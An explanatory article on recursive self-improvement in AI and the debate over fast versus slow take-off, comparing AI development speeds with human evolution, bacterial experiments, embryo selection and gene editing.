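# Recursive self-improvement: how fast AI could rewrite itself, compared with biological evolution

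## What self-improvement means and how its speed is measured

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a successor, and the improved system then does the next round. Living things also change over generations, through mutation and natural selection, but a human generation takes decades, while a computer can run an altered program within seconds. Because of this difference, some researchers expect that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it would go from human ability to far beyond it in months or even days. Others expect the process to slow down or stall, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or because training a new model takes a long time no matter who designs it.

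*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" in texts from 2001 and 2008. He plausibly coined it too, though the paper calls its origin unclear. Some AI companies now apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving models, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports, while others apply it only to AI that does the whole job by itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses the wide sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The wide sense is better for asking about speed because it doesn't presuppose how fast the improvement is. However, recursive self-improvement in this sense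 has been going on for years, so reports that it has "begun" are not very informative.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many authors date to 1965, gave the original argument in a few lines. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
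2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning behind step 3. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something better than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the machine, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

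Step 4 needs more than this. As Ord points out, Good assumes that the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second and the second a third. Each successor must also be easy enough for its predecessor to design, a premise Good never states. Chalmers ranks the machines by ability but doesn't say how far apart they are. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent more capable than the first, the third 5 percent more capable than the second, and the fourth 2.5 percent more capable than the third, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is more capable than its designer, as the argument requires, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. An explosion requires ability to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the next step.

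There is decent evidence that difficulty can grow quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. The industry sustained this pace between 1971 and 2014 only by using vastly more labor and capital, because the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Good's defenders could reply that the doublings continued, but the extra effort came from outside the chips. A machine that improves itself unaided would have to supply that effort out of its own gains, and Good's four steps don't address whether those gains would be large enough. Cunningham and colleagues turn this question into a formal condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.

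Chalmers's version of the argument is more careful than Good's. He splits it into an equivalence premise (there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human), an extension premise (soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than any human) and an amplification premise (soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse). Each holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the AI. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. The amplification premise includes the premise missing from Good's argument, and a skeptic like Thorstad, who is willing to grant human-level AI for the sake of argument, disagrees with Chalmers there.

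### What an AI system can change

Good wrote about "machines" in general. An AI system today has at least three parts that a person or the system itself could change, and these parts behave very differently.

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned, and a large model has many billions of them. No programmer wrote them, and people usually can't tell what a particular one does, so the practical way to change them is more training, in which the model works through more examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. A light adjustment may take hours, while training a large model from scratch can take months.

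The training code is the software that adjusts a model's weights, together with the choice of data and settings. An AI system can edit this code in minutes, but the edit doesn't change the model that made it. The benefit comes only when somebody trains a model with the new code.

The scaffold is the ordinary code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. A change to this code takes effect the next time the program runs, so the scaffold is where an AI system most resembles a program that rewrites itself. But the model stays the same, which probably limits how much a better scaffold can achieve.

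Self-modification means a program changes its own code, weights or scaffold. Building a successor means training a new model. Ord and common usage count both as recursive self-improvement, but a cycle of self-modification can take minutes, while building a successor takes at least as long as a training run.

AI has assisted its own development for some time. Ord's examples include better optimization algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient method of multiplying matrices in 2022. Programmers also routinely use one generation of models to write code for the next. As of September 2026, Fortune reports, the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude was "leading" 26 percent of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

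Replacing the researchers is a further step, which Cunningham and colleagues divide in two. AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. It is automated only when AI actually does the work, which regulation or slow adoption could delay. Whether AI replaces researchers or only assists them matters a great deal for speed. If humans must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, and that work can't overlap with the rest, the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly.

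### Fast and slow take-off

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A take-off is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or more, which is roughly how Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divide the scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), instead calls a take-off fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A six-month take-off is fast on the first scale and moderate on the second, so some apparent disagreements about speed are only about what these words mean.

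All these definitions depend on when AI reached human ability, and people will not agree on the date. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output instead. Take-off is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if output doubles within one year without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow take-off would therefore involve growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades.

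Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, searched historical estimates of world output for cases that fail this test, in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over an interval up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such remote periods are very rough, so they show at most that sudden accelerations are rare and may have happened before.

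A more serious worry is that output may be the wrong thing to measure. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and argues that AI could develop gradually for years before it shows up in the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of output and doubles every six months, while the rest of the economy stands still. The first one-year doubling of the total then starts late in the third year, and no four-year doubling comes before it. By Christiano's test that is a fast take-off, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to using output as a proxy. An advantage of the test is that two people who disagree could use it to settle a bet.

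### Gain and generation time

Bostrom also offered a formula for the speed of self-improvement, in which the growth rate of a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether from human engineers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise steeply once the system supplies most of it, because a smarter system contributes more. If recalcitrance does not rise as well, growth keeps accelerating. Good's unstated premise is about recalcitrance.

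Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow from the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured recalcitrance, and researchers can only infer it afterwards from how much a system improved for a known amount of effort.

A cruder formula is easier to apply to organisms and machines alike:

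*rate of improvement = gain per generation ÷ generation time*

Generation time is the time it takes one AI version, or one parent organism, to produce a successor that can itself produce a successor. A new version that plays no part in making the next one does not complete a generation, however often the company releases updates. If each generation improves ability by a fraction *g* and the gains compound, ability grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)^(*t*/*T*) over a time *t*, where *T* is the generation time.

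Short generations produce little improvement if each gain is tiny. An AI system that revises its scaffold every hour and gets 0.001 percent better each time would go through 8,760 generations in a year and end about 9 percent better. A system that trains a successor only twice a year, each 50 percent better than the last, would end the year 125 percent better. To match that, the hourly system would need gains about nine times as large. If improvements get harder to find, so that the hourly gains start at 0.001 percent and each is just 1 percent smaller than the one before, the system would improve by only about 0.1 percent in total, even if it kept revising itself forever.

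A quick edit-and-run cycle does not by itself produce quick improvement, so a comparison of AI with evolution has to consider both generation time and the improvement per generation. Either can change over time. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which generation time shrinks. Suppose AI designers need two years of work to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling then takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this at some point. But the argument also treats the entire cycle as thinking time, which overlooks a practical limit that comes well before the physical one. If one of the first two years is spent building a chip factory, and faster thinking does not speed up construction, no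 later cycle can take less than a year. Ord makes generation time central to his mathematical model for much the same reason.

The formula doesn't specify what kind of gain is being measured. Most recent work on the speed of AI progress uses one of two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero, so a gain is meaningful in points but not as a percentage.

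The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled human, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means the system completes about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, however long the system itself takes. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the ECI for their own calibration, caution that both measures have flaws. Neither directly tests how good a system is at building its successor, which is the ability Good's argument depends on.

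## How fast evolution and gene editing work, compared with editing a program

How fast something improves depends on how much it gains per generation and how long each generation takes. Biologists have estimated both for living things, and their estimates help test the idea that machines will improve faster than living things simply because they can go through more generations.

### Natural selection in humans

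Mutations, which are random changes in DNA, make individuals differ, and children inherit these differences from their parents. In natural selection, variants that lead their carriers to have more surviving children make up a larger share of the next generation. As this repeats, useful variants build up in the population, even though mutations arise whether or not they are useful.

Suppose one person in a thousand carries a gene variant that leads to 1 percent more children. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by 1 percent each generation, so it takes about 690 generations, or roughly 17,000 years at 25 years per generation, before half the population carries the variant. People have two copies of most genes, which changes the details but not the scale. A new mutation begins in a single person, not one in a thousand, and usually disappears by chance. Even with a 1 percent advantage,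 it has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading.

Mutations are plentiful. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, studied a family of 28 people and estimated that each child has between 98 and 206 new mutations. About 75 of these change a single letter of DNA, and at least three quarters of all new mutations come from the father. One family is a small sample, but *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism* reports a similar figure, about 70 single-letter changes, from 33 families.

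People pass on their DNA very accurately, with roughly one wrong letter in 85 million, but a person's genome has over six billion letters. The eight billion people alive today therefore carry about 600 billion single-letter changes that their parents did not have, or nearly a hundred for every letter in the genome. In a population this large, the slow part is sorting the useful mutations from the rest, which happens only as people have children.

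Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts generation times for humans and great apes at 19 to 29 years, with a median of about 25. Researchers have often assumed 15 to 20 years for the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, although *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* cites an estimate of 26.3. These differences are too small to matter for a comparison with software.

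Gingerich combined 14 earlier studies, covering 233 fossil specimens, to measure how quickly the brain grew in the lineage that led to modern humans. Over the last 3.2 million years, brain volume increased by about 0.416 natural-log units per million years, which is a factor of 1.5 per million years and 3.8 over the whole period. A million years contains 40,000 generations of 25 years, so the average change per generation was

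*0.416 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 0.00001*

or about 0.001 percent. For a brain of modern size, that is 0.015 cubic centimeters, less than a third of a drop of water. People alive at the same time differ far more than this. The standard deviation of human brain volume is about 10 percent, so it took the lineage almost 10,000 generations, or 240,000 years, to move the average by one standard deviation.

From the same fossils, Gingerich infers that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation, over a thousand times the long-run rate, with increases and decreases mostly cancelling out. This figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has skulls from successive generations of one population, but it matches the median from field studies of living species. Random steps of that size would typically have added up to around 50 standard deviations over the whole period. The actual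 change was only 13, so something apparently held brain size in place for long stretches. Gingerich finds growth mainly from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, with little net change in the other periods. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a smoother process, in which brains grew gradually within each species and faster in the later ones.

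### Lenski's experiment with bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that shows what happens when generations are much shorter. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, he started with twelve flasks of the bacterium *E. coli* in a glucose solution. Every day since then, with a few interruptions, researchers have moved 1 percent of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day, or one every 3.6 hours. Lenski's former colleague Jeffrey Barrick now runs the experiment, which resumed at generation 82,000 in September 2025 (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*). Humans would take about two million years to go through 82,000 generations.

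The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, and the bacteria revive when thawed, so evolved bacteria can compete directly against their ancestors. The researchers mix the two in one flask and count each kind at the start and at the end, telling them apart by the color of their colonies. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. At a fitness of 1.7, the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times while the ancestors double once.

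Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. With *w* for fitness and *t* for the number of generations, these are:

- hyperbolic: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)
- power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

The hyperbolic curve levels off at about 1.70, while the power law keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly. To see which predicted better, the team ran over 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The hyperbolic curve predicted a total gain of 1.3 percent over this period, and the power law predicted 3.9 percent. The actual gain was 5.1 percent, and all nine populations they tested improved.

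Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, re-analyzed the data from the first 50,000 generations and found that the power law also fits better than the hyperbolic curve under a different definition of fitness. With the usual definition, however, the power law accounts for only slightly more of the variation in their fit (70 percent) than the hyperbolic curve does (68 percent). The power law's successful prediction is better evidence for it than the fit. There was no sign of a ceiling after 60,000 generations, but this doesn't establish that fitness can rise forever.

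How much the gains shrank matters more for self-improvement. On the power law, fitness rose by 26 percent in the first 2,000 generations, or about 0.012 percent per generation. Between generations 50,000 and 60,000, the measured gain was 2.7 percent, or less than 0.0003 percent per generation. The gain per generation was about forty times smaller, even though the number of generations per day was the same. On the fitted curve, the bacteria became 50 percent fitter than their ancestors in under six years of growth. If the curve continues to hold, they would need nearly 120 years to become twice as fit as their ancestors.

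*What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons for the slowdown. Lineages with different useful mutations compete, so many of those mutations are lost. A useful mutation also tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit, which is a biological example of improvements becoming harder to find.

Several of the populations evolved faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates, and their fitness then rose faster, though it did not keep accelerating. This is probably the closest the experiment has come to recursive self-improvement, because evolution had changed the process that produces the mutations it depends on.

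More generations give a rare change more chances to happen, but they don't guarantee it. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in all twelve flasks from the start. As of 2015, none of the other eleven populations could do this.

The bacteria's improvement is narrower than "70 percent fitter" might suggest. They have become better at competing for glucose in a flask that somebody replaces every day. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that the evolved bacteria outnumber their ancestors when the two compete, but produce fewer (though larger) cells when they grow alone.

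### Embryo selection

People could try to speed things up by choosing the genetic changes themselves. Embryo selection does this during in vitro fertilization. A clinic tests several embryos and ranks them by polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose from the top of the ranking. In standard deviations of the trait, the expected gain is

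*gain = i × √(R² ÷ 2)*

where *R²* is the share of the variation in the trait that the score predicts, and *i* is how far the best embryo's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The division by 2 is necessary because siblings have only about half as much genetic variation between them as strangers.

With ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. If the score predicted half of all variation, the gain would be 0.77 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points of IQ, the figure Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* for choosing the best of ten. If the score predicts only 5 percent, the gain falls to 0.24 standard deviations, or less than 4 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise that gain to only 0.40 standard deviations.

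The pessimistic version looks closer to the truth at present. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* lists low predictive power, uneven performance across populations and the limited genetic diversity of sibling embryos among the problems with polygenic embryo screening. For diseases, *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) showed that the benefit varies with the rule parents use to choose an embryo. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary on that study, interpreted its framework as predicting few benefits. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the method as experimental, with most of the data coming from modeling rather than clinical outcomes. For traits that matter in adulthood, outcomes won't be known for decades.

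Still, even 0.24 standard deviations in one generation would be over two thousand times the average change per generation in hominin brain size. This is a loose comparison between different traits, and only the children of parents who used the method would benefit. But it shows that embryo selection and natural selection are slow for different reasons. Embryo selection could produce a fairly large gain per generation, but it is slow because the children have to grow up. If the aim is for smarter people to invent better methods of selection, each round takes at least 25 years, and longer if they first have to train as scientists.

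### Editing genes directly

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change to descendants. Unlike embryo selection, it could introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited.

For a trait like intelligence, it is hard to know what to edit. The variants in a polygenic score correlate with the trait but need not cause it, so editing one of them might do nothing. Each variant has a very small effect, so a noticeable improvement would take many edits, and each edit could cause an unintended change elsewhere in the genome. Descendants could inherit these mistakes. Researchers would have to wait about twenty years to find out whether an edit had improved an adult ability, and longer to learn whether it was safe for the next generation.

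Gene editing can be much faster if the problem is simple enough. In 2025 doctors treated an infant for CPS1 deficiency, a rare disorder in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the body. According to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, about half of babies with the early-onset form die in infancy. A baby develops the disorder only if both copies of one gene are faulty. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* describes the treatment, which aimed to correct a single wrong letter in one of this patient's two faulty copies.

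The doctors used a base editor, a tool that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. As *Long-read sequencing and next-generation CRISPR editors* explains, a modified protein nicks one strand at the target, and an attached enzyme alters a nearby letter. In this patient's version, the enzyme converts A into a molecule that the cell reads as G. A short piece of RNA guides the editor to the target, and tiny fat particles carry the editor into the body.

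Besides designing the editor, the doctors had to sequence the baby's genome, grow liver cells specific to the patient, develop the editing strategy, and test its safety in mice and primates, according to *Two Classes of Protein Therapeutics*. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the treatment within about six months. The baby had his first dose at about seven months old and a second at about eight months, according to *CRISPR Technology*. He could then eat more protein, needed less medication, and went through viral infections without a dangerous build-up of ammonia.

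Six months is very fast for medicine, but the doctors were correcting one letter of DNA in one patient, whose disease was deadly enough to justify taking risks. Enhancing a healthy embryo would not justify the same risks, so it would presumably need much longer trials. The treatment targeted the patient's liver, so his future children should not inherit the correction. It also didn't make anyone better at designing the next treatment, so repeating it would not be recursive self-improvement, however quickly doctors could do it.

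### What makes a program easier to change

Software avoids most of these delays. A computer can copy a program exactly, so a good version can last as long as someone keeps the file. A child, however, receives a random half of each parent's genes and a hundred or so new mutations, which breaks up good combinations of genes.

A programmer or an AI system can also change a single line of a program, test it, and go back to the previous version if the result is worse. Bacteria are closer to software than people are in this respect. When the pandemic halted Lenski's experiment for six months in 2020, the researchers used frozen samples to restart it exactly where they had stopped. A person can't be restored to an earlier version this way, and testing a change to a person may take a large part of a lifetime.

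Many copies of a program can run at once, each with a different edit. Evolution is parallel too, since every child is a separate trial. But useful mutations in separate lineages of Lenski's bacteria have to compete, because the bacteria reproduce asexually and a lineage can't simply take on another's mutation. A programmer who finds useful edits in two copies of a program can often put both into the next version, provided they don't conflict.

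Copying a model's weights also copies everything the model learned in training, and it takes minutes or hours. People have to teach each generation from the beginning, and a student needs years to learn what a teacher knows. However, books and schools make the human disadvantage smaller than a purely genetic comparison would suggest.

The owner of a program can also give it more hardware. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that hominin brains grew roughly fourfold in seven million years, from about 350 milliliters to a peak average of 1,499. A company can order four times as many chips and have them within months or years, even if it has to wait for factories and power supplies.

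These advantages apply fully to the scaffold and the training code, which are ordinary text, but only partly to the weights. An engineer can copy, restore and distribute weights as easily as any other file, but can't read or improve them line by line.

### Why 237,000 is the wrong ratio

A naive way to measure the difference in speed is to count cycles. A human generation of 27 years, which is within Gingerich's range, contains

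*27 × 365.25 × 24 ≈ 237,000 hours*

so a program that edits itself every hour goes through about 237,000 cycles in one human generation. The arithmetic is correct, but it greatly overstates how much faster AI would improve.

Not every cycle brings an improvement, because many edits do nothing or make a program worse, just as most mutations don't help an organism. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks go through generations about 65,000 times as fast as humans, yet they took some 60,000 generations to become 70 percent fitter under constant conditions.

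Even if every hourly edit did help, the gains could be small. The program in the earlier example gets 0.001 percent better every hour, which happens to be the average growth of the hominin brain per generation. It would take about 15 years to improve by the same proportion as hominin brains grew in 3.2 million years. That is much faster than evolution, but it isn't an intelligence explosion. For a fast take-off, each cycle has to achieve much more than a generation of natural selection did. The number of cycles doesn't show how much each one achieves, but deliberate edits could well achieve that much, since they can be aimed at a particular result, unlike mutations. If so, the ratio would understate the difference for the parts of an AI system that can change hourly.

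Hourly cycles are also unrealistic for the most important part of an AI system, the weights, which hold much of a large model's ability. Weights are a bit like the many genes behind a complex trait, because most matter very little individually and researchers don't know which ones to change. In practice, researchers have to train the model instead of editing its weights directly.

Training a large model takes weeks or months. A 27-year human generation is long enough for 324 versions if each takes one month, 108 if each takes three, and 54 if each takes six. Testing would reduce these numbers, and shorter training runs would raise them. A ratio of about a hundred is still a large advantage, particularly as a new model can be much better than the last, but it is about two thousand times smaller than the naive figure.

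A more basic objection to the ratio is that human generations are the wrong baseline. People invented computers by learning, doing research and building on each other's work, all within ordinary lifetimes and without waiting for better genes. Human research teams already produce new AI models within months. Whether AI would speed this up depends on how its research compares with theirs. It might be twice as fast or a hundred times as fast, and the length of a human generation doesn't help us estimate which.

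The table below compares the biological processes with the two main ways of changing an AI system. The gains measure different things, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Process | Time for one round | Gain per round | Main limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hominin brain growth (Gingerich) | About 25 years | 0.001 percent in volume, on average | Long childhoods; changes that cancel out |
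| *E. coli* in Lenski's experiment | 3.6 hours | 0.012 percent in fitness at first; under 0.0003 percent after 50,000 generations | Diminishing returns; competition between lineages |
| Embryo selection | About 25 years | 0.24 standard deviations, if parents choose the best of ten and the score predicts 5 percent of the variation | Weak scores; decades before anyone knows the results |
| Personalized base editing | About six months | One corrected letter, which children should not inherit | Design and safety testing for each patient |
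| Editing a scaffold or training code | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Anything from harmful to substantial | The model itself stays the same until somebody retrains it |
| Training a new large model | Weeks to months | Varies widely | Computing time and cost |

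## What human evolution suggests about fast take-off

Human evolution is the only process so far that has produced a human-level mind without help from one, so it offers some evidence on how much each improvement to a mind achieves and whether the next one is harder to find. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago. Since then, our brains have grown to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and we have done things chimpanzees have not, such as building nuclear reactors and landing on the Moon.

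### Yudkowsky's argument from hominin brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this history to argue for a fast take-off. He wants to know how much ability a mind gets back when it invests its ability in improving itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection is a slow and blind way to improve anything.
2. It made fairly modest changes to the hominin brain.
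3. Those changes had enormous effects on what the species could do.
4. Later improvements did not take far more evolutionary effort than earlier ones. In particular, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
5. So the returns to better cognition did not fall off sharply over this range, and there is no known reason why they should start to do so just above the human level.

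Natural selection improved hominin brains from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would supply the effort itself, as in Bostrom's formula. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve. He gives no equations for it, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let *C* be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and *I* its intelligence. For a mind that improves itself,

*dC/dt = b × I*

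where *b* is how much effort each unit of intelligence contributes per year. If intelligence rises in proportion to *C*, it grows exponentially. If it rises with the square of *C*, it becomes infinite in finite time, at least on paper. If it rises only with the square root of *C*, it grows in a straight line, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record looks linear or somewhat better than linear. He therefore expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck early, because it isn't smart enough to find useful changes, or to start improving very fast. He expects few systems to spend long in between.

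### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is the safest. Most useful mutations disappear by chance, and the rest take hundreds of generations to spread. Unlike engineers, natural selection also can't plan ahead. It has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, although they work very well, because a partly formed wheel is of little use.

The second premise is solid for brain size but less so for brain design. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in how the brain works. If size were enough, he argues, evolution would have produced human intelligence sooner, since strong selection can enlarge organs quickly. His evidence that the design changes were modest is that human brains still look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and that there wasn't time for a long series of changes that each depended on the last. But nobody knows how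 many of the small changes mattered.

Yudkowsky argues that better thinking remained useful throughout hominin evolution. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking was apparently still worth the energy it used. This is decent evidence against sharply diminishing returns over most of the period. The evidence is weaker for the most recent part, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and Yudkowsky grants that the benefit may have leveled off. This is a difficulty for his argument, because an AI that had reached human level would be starting from that point.

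The fourth premise treats time as a measure of effort. If selection for intelligence became much stronger, later years represent more effort than earlier ones, and returns on that effort could have fallen without progress visibly slowing. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably grew stronger, as hominins competed more with their brains and less with their bodies. But he argues that this can't hide a steep fall in returns, because a mutation with a tiny advantage hardly ever spreads, so every mutation that did spread must have given more than a tiny advantage.

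However, this puts a minimum on the number of surviving children, not on the gain in intelligence. If people compete mainly with each other, being very slightly smarter than a rival might give a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts this for runaway sexual selection, where everyone wants the smartest mate, but considers it a "baroque" way to defend the idea of diminishing returns. It seems less far-fetched than he suggests, because one prominent theory is that hominin brains grew to cope with larger social groups.

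Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns fell steeply, other species should be close behind us, just as many species are poisonous and none is so far ahead that it has taken over. But humans did have close competitors, such as the Neanderthals, who survived until about 40,000 years ago and whom our ancestors may have helped to wipe out. Today's gap is partly due to their extinction.

### Culture and the debate with Hanson

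The third premise, that better brains had enormous effects, is the most controversial. On Gingerich's figures, hominin brains stopped growing about 10,000 years ago, and our most impressive achievements all came later. Something other than bigger brains must therefore account for much of the progress from stone axes to nuclear reactors.

The economist Robin Hanson's answer is culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI would be able to improve itself very quickly. Much of their disagreement was about whether one project would leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations by many people and firms, so that no single system would get far ahead. He still expected rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had forecast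 in 1998 that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky points out that China's economy could grow faster than Australia's because it was importing knowledge that already existed elsewhere, while chimpanzees couldn't import hominin genes and so fell further and further behind. AI developers have so far been more like countries, since they publish some of their research, hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. This could change if a leading company kept its best methods secret, and Yudkowsky thinks that large enough returns would let one project win even without that secrecy.

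Research on cultural learning supports Hanson's reading of the human record. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe the Central Inuit, who lived in small groups in the Arctic, where winter temperatures averaged around −25°C. To survive, they needed well-made caribou-skin clothing, carefully designed snow houses, and, because there was no wood, carved soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. A clever person who arrived without this knowledge would probably freeze before working it all out alone. If human success depends this heavily on inherited know-how, a better brain by itself achieves far less than the gap between humans and chimpanzees suggests.

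Yudkowsky gives several answers to this objection. He argues that culture needs brains that can use it. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, he thinks, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans have already got most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, since we have to explain things to each other slowly, in words, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills. If the first 1 percent of sharing were worth more than the other 99, as a critic could reply, it would be hard to explain why the printing press apparently led to larger gains than writing, which had crossed the threshold thousands of years earlier. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed some one-time thresholds, but not that none are left.

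One of his examples of how badly human minds combine is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. He adds in a later footnote that Kasparov read the team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the example considerably.

The cultural explanation does not clearly favor slow take-off. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture suddenly becomes much more useful once copying is accurate enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong. At 90 percent accuracy that is 10 learners, and at 95 percent it is 20. A small improvement in individual brains could therefore have produced a large jump in what groups knew. One commenter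 objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills need not jump even if each skill takes hold suddenly.

For AI, though, much of this gain has already happened. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't have to wait for culture to begin. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and rejects a newer version of the evolution argument. In that version, evolution built human minds, which then progressed far faster than evolution did, so training might likewise create something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training can add them. If humans pulled ahead largely because they began to accumulate culture, it is much less clear that AI has a similar jump to come.

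### Christiano's reply about selection

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow take-off, made a different objection in 2018. In the passage that Ngo quotes, he writes that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for doing science or accumulating culture. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but that natural selection didn't favor because they didn't lead to more offspring. Once such changes did lead to more offspring, our ancestors made many easy gains in a short time. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy gains early and progress should be smoother.

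A commenter on Ngo's post gave the example of a physicist who turns to abstract algebra and learns it unusually quickly. Anyone who measured only algebra would see a sudden jump, although the physicist had been making steady progress in physics for years. On this view, developers only have to measure the right thing, even if they are no better than evolution at finding improvements.

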